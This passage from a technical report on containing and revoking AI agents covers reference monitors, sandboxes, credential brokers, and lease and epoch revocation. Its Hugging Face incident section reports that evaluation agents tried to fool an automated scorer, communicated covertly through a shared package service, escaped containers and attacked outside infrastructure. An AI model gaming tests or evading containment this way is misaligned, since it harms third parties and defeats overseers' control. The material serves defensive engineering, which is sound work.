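The first two correspond roughly to "tamper-proof" and "always invoked". If someone compromises the control itself, the log would reveal it, but only afterwards. Dobrin and Chmiel say that none of the four is a new security idea. They criticize rival products, including Microsoft's toolkit, for letting the agent's own software decide whether to invoke the control.

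They tested the program on a replica of a system their company runs in production, a self-improving "world model" that proposes and applies changes to its own components.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision function alone, in one process | 100 authorisation requests | No bypass |
| Decision function in a clean virtual machine | 102 authorisation requests | No bypass |
| Compiled program serving the full application | 6,038 authorisation requests | No bypass |
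| Program built to escape, changing the system's components | 1,000 changes | Refused all 704 to the safety-critical core, allowed 296 harmless ones |
| Further changes with the kill switch on | 300 changes | Refused all 300, including 91 harmless ones |

The first three rows total 6,240 authorisation round-trips without a bypass. The last row is the most relevant here because it shows the switch refusing everything, not just what looks dangerous.

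Dobrin and Chmiel say their count covers only the classes of attack they tried and is "not a completeness proof". They did not confirm that authorised changes took lasting effect, and they assumed that the attacker couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the policy service's settings. The evidence comes from one self-modification loop in one application, and no outside team has attacked a live deployment.

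These results also call for caution because the same authors built both the control and its adversary, and the system under test was not a language-model agent with a shell. Anderson had already warned against drawing comfort from failed break-ins. The outcome of such tests depends heavily on who carries them out, and if the testers fail, the system's security is unknown. That warning seems too harsh for the 300 refusals, which test a simple rule, but it applies well to the 6,240 round-trips.

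A proof would be stronger, and Dobrin and Chmiel have a partial one. They used automatic verification to prove that one function in a circuit breaker never permits a request it should refuse, whatever the input. The circuit breaker is a client-side component that blocks requests after the control becomes unreachable. Authorisation signing, the log and policy evaluation have been tested but not proved correct. Hostile code that shares a process with the circuit breaker could still alter it despite the proof, so the separate program still has to refuse the request on its own.

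This kill switch withholds authorisation, but it does not stop the code or restrict what the code can reach by other routes. Dobrin and Chmiel recommend using it with a sandbox. In their threat model, the host and the network around the agent are trusted, so the deployment has to ensure that the control sits on the only path.

### Revocation depends on isolation

The same dependence appears in systems designed for revocation. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that stay usable after the subtask that justified them has ended. It presents PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents. When an agent needs a file outside its initial permissions, it asks for access. If the task's written rules allow this, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of operation and that grant. When a trusted event, such as the tests passing, ends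 the subtask, PORTICO withdraws the handle and refuses later attempts to use it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. After the subtask ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old permission, while the other version allowed all 10. In a separate audit of outdated write permissions, forbidden writes succeeded in none of the 6 cases with PORTICO and in all 6 without revocation. The samples are small, but the comparison isolates the effect of revocation well because the two versions differed in nothing else.

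Santos-Grueiro's result assumes that the attacker can influence the model through files, documents and misleading tool output. However, "runtime compromise or bypass of the mediated path is outside the threat model", and PORTICO trusts the host runtime or an external sandbox. This scope is reasonable for a study of when permissions should end, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover hostile code running on the host.

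Suppose that PORTICO governed the maintenance agent and had given it temporary write access to a deployment file. After the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant, and the model can no longer edit the file through its tools. Hostile code in the test worker can still change the file without the grant, because it runs under an account with write access. PORTICO's log would correctly record that the grant had closed, and the operator might conclude from this that nothing could still write to the file. Khan's SoundGate also depends on actions passing through it, which is why Khan had the Linux kernel block other network routes.

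Revocation can also come too late, and isolation alone doesn't prevent this. If PORTICO has already permitted an action when the grant closes, the action can still take effect. Santos-Grueiro's tests avoided this by handling requests one at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to put the closure and the action in a strict order, or check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect.

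The boundary also depends on the gateways, because isolating the build host does not stop the use of keys that have already left it. The operator needs the boundary to force requests through the gateways, and the gateways to refuse whatever has already got out. The boundary has to exist before the agent starts, because closing it at 3:10 does not contain anything that left in the previous twenty minutes.

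### Why a faster kill is not enough

Many harmful effects, such as deleted files, merged changes or data sent out, build up over time, so stopping the process sooner reduces them. This lends some support to the argument that isolation is only necessary because the kill is slow, and that an automatic switch could end the process before it did any harm.

But the delay includes the time it takes to notice the hostile code and decide to stop it, as well as the time the signal takes to arrive. In the example, the code had twenty minutes before the operator acted. If the stop then took ten seconds to reach the worker, a switch that worked in ten milliseconds would shorten the total by less than one per cent.

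An automatic monitor could shorten the remaining delay, but only if it detects the hostile activity. Copying a credential can look like an ordinary file read, and the maintenance agent has legitimate reasons to schedule jobs. Hostile code can also do these things first and wait before doing anything conspicuous. The copied credentials and scheduled jobs may then already be in place when the monitor detects a problem, and even an instant kill would not remove them.

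Detection is fast enough if the monitor examines every action before it takes effect and blocks the ones it should. To do this, the monitor must be somewhere the code can't alter it and on every path the code could use. Those are the first two requirements of a reference monitor, so making the kill fast enough this way means building the isolation it was supposed to replace.

Isolation also makes killing the process less urgent. Once a boundary cuts the build host off from the gateways and the rest of the network, the test worker can't merge a change or send out another key. The operator then has time to choose how to stop the worker. If the code might destroy files on the host, though, freezing the worker still comes first.

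## Choosing an isolation boundary outside the agent's reach

The boundary around the maintenance agent must exist before the agent starts, and something with more privilege than the agent's code can gain must enforce it. Several mechanisms can do this, differing mainly in how much software must be free of serious flaws for the boundary to hold and in what the agent still shares with other systems.

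### From a filtered process to a separate machine

A program has to make a system call to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. The lightest boundary is a filter that makes the kernel refuse some of these calls. Linux has one called seccomp, and a process cannot remove a seccomp filter once it applies. The filter can refuse a whole kind of call, but it cannot read the file name that a program passes, so it cannot allow access to one file and refuse access to another.

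*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a more selective version for coding agents. It intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out and compares them with a prepared policy and with earlier decisions from the same run. If neither determines whether to allow a call, a language model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, using injected instructions, malicious tools, and poisoned scripts and repositories. Without AgentBouncer, 338 succeeded, and with it, 36 did. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer as without it.

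In one of their cases, which also bears on the argument about faster kills, a rival defence detected a malicious tool deleting a system file and killed its process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer refused the deletion and let the agent finish its task. Still, 36 successful attacks out of 340 are too many for a boundary that has to hold against hostile code on its own. Joos and Pradel also assume that the attacker cannot compromise the kernel.

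A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, usually with a system-call filter and a control group. All containers on a host share its kernel, so hostile code that exploits a flaw in any part of the kernel it can reach may take over the host and every other container on it.

A user-space kernel reduces that exposure. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most of a container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Hostile code would generally have to break into gVisor first and then attack the host's kernel from there.

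A small virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, enforces the boundary with help from the processor. If the code gains root, it controls the kernel inside the virtual machine, but it must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or processor to escape. Firecracker, a hypervisor that Amazon built for short-lived workloads, simulates only a handful of devices, which leaves less to attack.

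Virtual machines on the same host still share a processor. This allows side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from the other program's effects on shared hardware, such as changes in memory access time. A separate physical host removes this problem, although it may still share a network, storage and services with other machines. A hardware monitor goes further by running the enforcement on a processor that never runs the agent's code.

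| Boundary | What enforces it | What the builder has to trust | What stays shared | How an outside operator cuts it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System-call filter | The host's kernel | The whole kernel and the filter's rules | Kernel, hardware, and often files and network | Kills the control group and blocks the host's traffic |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container service | Kernel, hardware, any shared folders | Freezes the container and disconnects its network, from the host |
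| User-space kernel | A program between the agent and the host's kernel | That program and the host's kernel | Hardware, part of the kernel, any shared folders | Freezes the sandbox and disconnects its network, from the host |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor | The hypervisor, the host and the processor | Hardware and any shared storage | Pauses the machine and detaches its network, from the host |
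| Separate host | The firewall or switch it connects to | That device and its management accounts | Network services and any shared storage | Closes the network port or cuts the power |
| Hardware monitor | A separate processor | Its firmware and its wiring | Whatever the monitor does not control | Sends the monitor a new policy over its own connection |

Speed should rarely be the deciding factor between these for an agent like this one. A fixed system-call filter and an ordinary container run at close to normal speed. According to gVisor's documentation, programs that make many system calls slow down most, and that would include a test suite that opens thousands of small files. Firecracker's specification allows at most 125 milliseconds between the start command and the virtual machine's first program. This delay is negligible in a forty-minute test run, though it could matter to a service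 that starts thousands of sandboxes a minute. AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds to a typical harmless task, which is tolerable for background work but irritating for a waiting developer. These figures come from different workloads, so a builder should time the real test suite before ruling anything out.

An important factor in choosing an isolation boundary is how well it lets an operator contain an agent in an emergency. When an operator pauses a virtual machine from the host, everything in it stops at once, including its scheduler, processes the harness lost track of, and code set to wipe the disk if the connection drops. The operator can then safely disconnect the network and copy the memory for investigators. Blocking traffic at a firewall without pausing the machine is less reliable. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator also has to drop those already open.

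### Network access for every tool

A boundary around computation achieves little if the code can still send data anywhere. Outgoing traffic, or egress, needs its own check, which harnesses often put in the wrong place.

Li and colleagues tested this in their experiment E2. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a built-in web-fetching tool that checks which host it is about to contact, but the shell does not. When a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, a shell command reached an internal host under all three harnesses.

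When a real model made the choices, Codex CLI's agent reached the internal host in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's did so in one of five, and Claude Code's never tried. All three used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their instructions and tools. Codex CLI, for example, has no fetching tool, so the model has to use the shell. With so few runs, even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57 per cent. The scripted result matters more for a kill switch, because hostile code will use an open route whether or not a model would choose it.

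Li and colleagues found the same gap with files. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, even in its most permissive mode. Although the agent's task was not malicious, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs with a real model, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

The egress rule should therefore be enforced from outside the virtual machine or host and apply to all of its traffic, including traffic from the test worker, a shell command or a hidden child process. The safest rule blocks every destination except those on a short list. The builder also has to check what each listed service can reach, because traffic can leave the boundary through an approved service that forwards requests.

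### Secrets the agent can use but not read

Code behind a strict network rule can still send a stolen key to an approved destination. Keys are easy to find on many machines because programs often receive them in environment variables, which are settings a process gets when it starts. Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked a real model to read such a secret five times under each harness, it printed the secret all five times under Codex CLI and four times under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time, though the harness didn't require it to.

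The alternative is a broker, a separate program that holds the secret and makes requests on the agent's behalf. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that works as follows:

1. The agent opens a session, and the broker learns from the operating system which process is calling.
2. The agent requests permission for a particular action, such as sending one kind of request to one address.
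3. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of uses.
4. The agent submits a request with the handle. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that nobody is replaying an old message, and that the destination and content match what it approved.
5. The broker adds the secret, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the reply.

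For a kill switch, the useful property is that the operator can revoke the handle and leave the underlying key alone.

Jin and colleagues tested whether prompts could make an agent reveal its credentials. With web requests, the two comparison systems gave the agent the key directly and leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never leaked it. The design almost guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended. In the tests with SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, no system leaked anything, and no system carried out an unauthorised request in either setting. These results give no evidence that CapSeal is safer than handing over the credentials. CapSeal's overhead is very low, at 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 for an SSH command over an open connection.

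CapSeal runs on the same machine as the agent and relies on the operating system to keep the two apart. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with root access from their threat model, since such attackers could read the secret from the broker's memory. The maintenance agent installs packages that might run hostile code as root, so its broker belongs on another machine, most naturally at the gateways. With any broker, hostile code that can use a valid handle can make any request the policy permits until the operator revokes the handle.

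### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when a boundary separates agents' computers but lets them share a service. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, with the safeguards it uses in its products turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container and no direct internet access. Agents got software packages from an internal service that stood in for the public registries.

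METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them fully from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the package service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

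The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of these had never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this effort, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer worked. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to a cluster of its computers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

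| What OpenAI meant to guarantee | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Agents in separate runs cannot communicate | About 1,200 agents used the package service as a message board |
| No uncontrolled traffic leaves the sandbox | Agents reached the public internet through the package service |
| Code stays inside its container | Agents gained root on the virtual machine around the sandbox on 9 July, and on an underlying worker machine on 19 July |
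| Agents use the package service only to install packages | Agents gained administrator control of it in June and again in July |

The first of these failures didn't require a break-in. METR notes that agents could leave messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, and that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Lampson's rule, that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves trusted or confined, covers this mistake. The containers were separate, but they could all call the same service.

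An agent with root on the virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached it through the package service, which had outside access, so a stricter rule on the agent's own connection would have made no difference.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and did not act on others. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service had failed under heavy use, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and launched a rebuilt version. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet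 through the rebuilt service and started a new message board.

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. The agents' activity wound down after many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and the alert that led OpenAI to the attack came a week later. On the day of that alert, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to the package service, using key material that earlier agents had left in its storage. This did not require the earlier agents to be running.

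The containment that OpenAI describes combined stopping, revoking and isolating:

- **19 and 20 July:** Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs and blocked new ones. They shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled the 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. They began rebuilding the compromised cluster. They also required a small virtual machine for every workload in that research environment, initially refused all outgoing traffic, and removed the package service from the environment altogether.
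- **23 July:** Staff reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind most of the attack had shut down, and OpenAI locked down the model files.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed because it received little traffic.

Since then OpenAI has been changing the boundary and setting targets for faster responses. Risky code has to run in a virtual machine, and two independent layers restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Supporting services must not offer a less protected way around either layer. The company is also preventing workloads from changing their own network rules, after agents created public entry points that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure. These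 repairs address what went wrong, but OpenAI's own description of them is weak evidence that they will hold.

Ordinary agents still need strong isolation, even though the incident happened under unusual test conditions. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. If these preliminary results hold up, that setup would make boundary failures much rarer, but it would not help against a poisoned package, whose code runs regardless of the model's instructions. Similar conditions could also easily arise in a company's maintenance work, where an agent might persist with a task it can't complete while within reach of a service it can misuse.

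METR's numbers are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, were missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact material before publication, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the account of the response depends on OpenAI's own statements.

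### Hardware monitors and physical cut-offs

Every boundary that runs on the agent's own processor depends on that processor to keep two kinds of code apart. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes to remove this dependence with a hypervisor designed to hold a malicious and very capable AI model. The design has no measured performance and would need new kinds of chips.

In the design, the model and the hypervisor run on different processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, which removes many side channels. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read their memory and switch them off. To use a network or a disk, the model must write a request to a small shared area of memory, where the hypervisor examines it before contacting the device.

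Operators could then choose among six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model works normally, under the hypervisor's usual checks.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its connections but stays powered, so operators can examine it.
4. **Offline:** all the processors lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse.
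5. **Decapitation:** the machinery damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware.

Mickens and colleagues also specify who may change the isolation level. Tightening it takes three of the seven administrators, and relaxing it takes five. The hypervisor's software can tighten it automatically but can never relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The design therefore fails closed, but any break in that connection causes a shutdown.

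The last three levels would be absurd for a maintenance agent, but the rules about people apply better. A company could let any single operator isolate an agent immediately and require two to reconnect it. A mistaken stop would waste some working time, but one deceived or careless operator could not reconnect an agent that was rightly isolated.

Part of the hardware idea is commercially available. NVIDIA says that its BlueField Astra architecture, announced in January 2026 for its Rubin servers, puts a separate processor in control of all network traffic to and from a server. Administrators set the rules through a port separate from the network the workload uses. NVIDIA also markets the same family of processors for detecting attacks on a running machine. If NVIDIA's claims about its own product are accurate, code with root on the server could not change the server's network rules, but it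 would keep running, and the administrators would still have to trust the processor's firmware.

Hardware of this kind would not have closed the gap at OpenAI by itself, because a rule that permits traffic to a shared package service still permits it when a separate processor enforces the rule.

### A boundary for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent has a shell, installs public packages and can change production systems, so containers that share a kernel with other work are a poor choice. Small virtual machines suit it better. They add little start-up time, they keep code contained even if it gains root inside them, and the operator can pause them from outside.

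The harness and the test worker each run in their own virtual machine on the build host, and the two sub-agents each run in their own on the second host. The four virtual machines share no folders. The agent's scheduled jobs run inside the harness's virtual machine, so the two o'clock job can't run while that machine is paused.

Each host restricts its own virtual machines' network access, and a firewall on a third device applies the same limits to the hosts. The firewall would still restrict code that escapes from a virtual machine. The harness may contact the three gateways, the package mirror and the model provider. The ticket-sorting sub-agent may contact only the ticket gateway and the model provider. The test worker may contact only the package mirror, since a test suite should not deploy software.

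**Secrets at the gateways.** Each gateway keeps the real credential and gives each virtual machine its own restricted handle, which the gateway accepts only from that machine. The agent's own model key also needs to stay outside the virtual machine, for example in a small proxy that adds the key to each request. Otherwise hostile code could copy the key and use it to run up a bill or run another agent.

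Agents can read from the **package mirror** but can't write to it, and it holds packages that someone has already approved. A separate machine fetches new ones. If an agent needs a package that is missing, the request goes to a person, which will sometimes be slow and annoying. A mirror that fetched anything on demand would be more convenient, but it would recreate the arrangement that failed at OpenAI.

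The sub-agents can still leave each other messages in code comments or tickets, because their work is to read and write them. The builder can't close this channel without ending the work. The gateways can at least record who wrote what and refuse further writes after a stop, whereas the message board in OpenAI's package service did neither.

At ten past three, working from a separate management machine that no agent can reach, the operator pauses all four virtual machines, blocks their traffic at the firewall, including any open connections, and tells the gateways to refuse their handles. In its twenty minutes, the poisoned package could still have read and altered the test worker's files, but it would have found no gateway key to copy and no route to the outside. If it had spread to the harness's virtual machine, it could also have made requests that the gateways allow, and any requests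 they had already accepted would still go through.

The agent could still escape this arrangement, mainly through a flaw in the hypervisor. Side channels between virtual machines are a smaller concern. If the build host also held something much more valuable than the agent's work, such as the company's release-signing key, the builder should move the agent to its own physical machine. For an agent that only sorted tickets and had no shell, a container with the same network rules would probably be enough.

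## Getting a revocation to every enforcement point

At ten past three, the operator told the maintenance agent's gateways to refuse the agent's handles. Whether and how soon each gateway does so depends on where it keeps its list of handles to refuse.

Suppose the cloud account's gateway runs as two copies on different hosts. A load balancer splits requests between them, and each copy keeps its list of revoked handles in its own memory. The operator's command reaches the first copy, which adds the handle to its list and reports success. The second copy can't access that list, so it keeps accepting the handle. About half of the agent's requests still get through, and an agent that retries after a refusal will soon reach the second copy. If the first copy then crashes and restarts, it loses its list.

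Writing the list to disk solves the restart problem. The second copy still needs either a message to stop accepting the handle or a mechanism that makes it stop without one.

Shutting down the issuer of the agent's credentials leaves a similar gap. Okta, an identity-management company, describes a kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless an administrator explicitly revokes them. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, which don't change when the issuer is shut down.

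### Push, polling, checks and leases

With push, a central revocation authority sends a message to every enforcement point as soon as the operator acts. The message usually arrives in well under a second, and push creates almost no traffic between revocations. However, a gateway that is restarting when the message is sent won't receive it and can't detect that it missed a revocation. The authority therefore has to keep a list of recipients and resend the message until each one acknowledges it. Parakhin (2026) points out in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that if the authority also waits for every acknowledgement before completing the revocation, a single offline recipient can make the process hang or fail open.

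With polling, each enforcement point requests the current state from the authority at a fixed interval. A lost reply matters less because another poll follows. The longest delay is one interval plus network time, and the average is about half an interval. Polling creates continuous load, even when nobody revokes anything.

The enforcement point can instead check with the authority before allowing each request. This removes nearly all the delay in revocation, but the authority has to keep up with every request the agents make. For example, the protocol in *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) decides whether to admit an agent's action partly from what the agent has done before, so each decision has to read stored state. The decision itself takes less than a microsecond, and the system handled 920,000 requests a second when the state was in local memory. When Fernandez added a five-millisecond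 delay to the state lookup, throughput fell to 470 requests a second.

A lease needs no revocation message. The enforcement point may honour the agent's authority for a fixed term and has to renew the lease before the term ends. To revoke the authority, the issuer refuses the next renewal.

Parakhin proposes a variant that counts calls instead of seconds. Each credential is good for a fixed number of calls, say 50, after which the agent has to return to the authority for a new credential.

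| Method | Longest delay after a revocation | Load on the authority | What a cut-off enforcement point does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | Network delay, if the message arrives | One message per enforcement point at each revocation, plus resends | Keeps accepting the agent |
| Polling | One interval plus network delay | One query per enforcement point per interval | Keeps accepting the agent, unless its last answer expires |
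| Check on every request | Only requests that have already passed the check | One query per agent request | Refuses everything, if it fails closed |
| Lease | The rest of the current term | One renewal per lease per term | Accepts the agent until the term ends, then refuses |
| Call budget | The rest of the current budget | One renewal per budget | Accepts the remaining calls, then refuses |

A polled answer that expires is effectively a short lease. For most gateways, the best default is probably to push revocations and also use leases. The push quickly stops the agent at every gateway that receives it, and any gateway that misses the push will still stop the agent when the lease expires.

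### Epochs and fences

A revocation also has to specify what it covers. A list of revoked handles keeps growing, and a gateway that has missed an entry cannot detect the gap. An epoch replaces the list with a counter. If the current epoch is 7, everything the authority issues carries a 7. The authority revokes all of it by raising the counter to 8, and a gateway that has the new number refuses anything marked 7. A gateway that missed several revocations needs only the latest number to catch up. Messages can arrive out of order, as long as each gateway keeps the highest number it has received.

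The drawback is that a single company-wide counter would revoke every agent's authority in order to stop one. Giving each agent its own counter avoids this, and the authority can also keep a company-wide counter for emergencies.

Even a gateway with up-to-date revocation data can approve a merge one second before a revocation, and the repository may then hold the merge in a queue for two minutes. A fence stops such a merge by having the repository compare the request's epoch with the current one immediately before committing the change, and refuse if the request is out of date. The comparison and the commit must be one indivisible step, for example a single database transaction, because otherwise a revocation could arrive between them.

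A request must keep its original epoch all the way through the queue. If the program that takes work off the queue attaches its own current epoch instead, old work will look new and can get past the fence.

The new number must also reach the fence. Engineers often use fences in storage systems, where a replacement machine takes over a job and presents a higher number than its predecessor, and the storage then refuses the old machine. A revoked agent may have no replacement to present the new number, 8, so the authority has to deliver it to the fence directly. This makes the fence one more place the revocation must reach, but it is still worthwhile because a single fence at a database can cover many gateways and queues that lead there. Many outside services offer no such check, and requests they have already accepted remain in-flight work.

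### Why nobody can inform an unreachable gateway

Suppose a network failure cuts the ticket gateway off from both the operator and the authority. If the operator revokes the agent's authority a minute later, the gateway receives exactly the same messages as it would have without the revocation, so its software handles the agent's next request the same way in both cases. It therefore either accepts the request even after a revocation or refuses it even when the agent is in good standing.

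No protocol can get around this, because a protocol can act only on the messages it receives. Spare network links and repeated messages make a complete loss of contact rarer. If a partition still happens, the builder can only choose which mistake the gateway makes, and has to choose beforehand.

Failing open keeps legitimate work going but lets an attacker keep using revoked authority by cutting the gateway off. Failing closed prevents that, but it lets anyone who can disrupt the network stop the company's agents, and an ordinary outage could trigger file-wiping malware like the npm example. With a lease, the gateway accepts requests until the term ends and then refuses them. This limits the harm, and a short network fault stops less work than it would if the gateway failed closed.

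That limit depends on the gateway measuring time correctly. It should count the term from when it sent its renewal request, since counting from the reply would add the reply's travel time to the lease. Its clock must also run at close to the right speed. If someone pauses the gateway's virtual machine for ten minutes, its clock may be ten minutes behind when it resumes, so it could honour an expired lease. A fence at the point of commitment would catch requests the gateway wrongly allows, if the new epoch has reached the fence.

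Signed permissions don't remove the need for contact either. With the Agent Control Protocol, one bank can admit another bank's agent using only the issuing bank's published key. But a valid signature proves only that the issuer once granted the permission. To find out whether the issuer has since withdrawn it, the receiving bank needs a current answer from the issuer or a service acting for it. Fernandez promises "formal propagation" when someone revokes a permission that one agent has passed to another. That promise can hold only while the revoking authority stays available, unless the permissions also expire soon.

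### The price of a lease

If a company has 1,000 enforcement points on 60-second leases and each renews once per term, its issuer receives about 17 renewals a second (1,000 ÷ 60), which an ordinary server handles easily. The main drawback is reduced availability, because if the issuer is down for longer than 60 seconds, all 1,000 enforcement points stop accepting legitimate work even though nobody has revoked anything.

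The table shows how many calls a fleet of 200 agents could make in the longest time a lease allows after a revocation. Each agent makes one call every two seconds, so the fleet makes 100 calls a second.

| Lease term | Renewals a second for 1,000 enforcement points | Most calls after a revocation | Issuer outage that stops all work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 200 | 500 | Longer than 5 seconds |
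| 60 seconds | 17 | 6,000 | Longer than 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 60,000 | Longer than 10 minutes |

Shorter outages also interrupt some enforcement points if each one renews only as its lease runs out. With renewals spread evenly over time, a 15-second outage interrupts about a quarter of the enforcement points. Renewing halfway through the term prevents this, since every lease then has at least 30 seconds left when the outage begins. But it doubles the load to about 33 renewals a second and raises the average time left on a lease when a revocation occurs from 30 seconds to 45, although the maximum is still 60.

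The number of leases matters more than their length if the builder issues a separate lease for each agent at each enforcement point. With 200 agents and 1,000 enforcement points, the system would need 200,000 leases and over 3,300 renewals a second. Using one lease per enforcement point, and sending every agent's current epoch with each renewal, reduces the rate to 17 a second.

Running several copies of the issuer makes outages rarer but brings back the problem of the two gateways, because an enforcement point might renew with a copy that has not received the revocation. The copies have to agree on the current epoch, and protocols such as Raft achieve this by requiring a majority to record a change before it takes effect. In a partition, the copies on the smaller side can neither renew leases safely nor record a new revocation, so an operator who can reach only those copies has to wait or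 find another route.

### A broker that polls every five seconds

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built and measured a system that combines several of these methods. The agent holds no credentials for production systems. It submits each proposed change to an approval service, which issues a signed certificate carrying the current epoch. The agent then takes the certificate to a broker, which performs these checks among others:

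1. The signature is valid and the certificate has not expired.
2. The request matches the change that the approval service certified.
3. The certificate's epoch equals the current one.
4. The system the agent wants to change is still in roughly the state that the approval service saw.
5. Nobody has used the certificate before.

If everything passes, the broker obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change. The cloud account must refuse changes by any other route.

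The broker polls for the epoch every five seconds and keeps each answer for at most five seconds. In He and Yu's measurements, the broker took at most 5.2 seconds after a rise in the epoch to refuse every request, and 2.6 seconds on average, about as expected for a five-second interval. They also simulated a partition in a test harness, and the broker refused all 1,000 requests once its last answer had expired. The simulation confirms the rule but is weaker evidence of how the broker would cope with a real network that drops some messages and delays others.

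For occasional high-risk changes, the broker could probably check with the revocation service every time instead of reading the epoch from the cache. Reading the cache took 0.03 milliseconds, and asking the service took 2.4. Both are small next to the delay the broker added, which was about 28 milliseconds for a change in Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, and about 137 for a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. The main argument for the cache is that it reduces load on the revocation service, which He and Yu mention as a concern for deployments with thousands of brokers.

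The 5.2 seconds covers only requests that the broker has not yet let through. A credential it has already obtained lasts another 60 seconds on Kubernetes and up to 900 on Amazon's cloud, where 900 seconds is the shortest session allowed. He and Yu tie each credential to the approved action and send requests through a proxy, which should make a stolen credential much less useful. But in the worst case, an attacker could steal a credential that the broker obtained just before the new epoch reached it, and the authority would last about 905 seconds after the revocation.

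The design also uses a single epoch for the whole system. Raising it to stop the maintenance agent would invalidate the unused certificates of every other agent, and they would all have to apply again.

### Counting calls instead of seconds

Parakhin borrows from processor design. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data from memory, and when one core changes the data, the other copies become out of date. A credential is also a copy of a decision that the authority may since have changed. Parakhin simulated four ways of dealing with this and counted the calls that agents made after a revocation:

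| Method | One very fast agent | Ten agents in a chain of delegation | Five agents, with a burst of suspicious activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic check | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Call budget | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The fast agent makes 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. Three of its four results follow from the settings. A push that takes 5 ticks to arrive lets through 500 calls, a 60-tick lease lets through 6,000, and a budget of 50 lets through 50. For the periodic check, Parakhin's formula adds the network delay to the 23-tick interval between checks. With the scenario's 5-tick delay, the formula gives 2,800 calls. It matches the observed 2,400 only because Parakhin uses a 1-tick delay for this calculation. The simulation is a useful worked example of the formulas but offers little independent evidence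 for them.

The other columns depend even more on the settings, and no method was best in all three comparisons. In the delegation chain, the lease did slightly better than the call budget because the revocation came when only 20 ticks of the 120-tick lease were left. In the burst scenario, no lease could expire because the lease term was 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted 300. Parakhin's claim that a call budget was 184 times better in that scenario mostly reflects this choice. Push did worse than periodic checks there because the message took 10 ticks to arrive, while the agents' next check happened to come about 2 ticks after the revocation.

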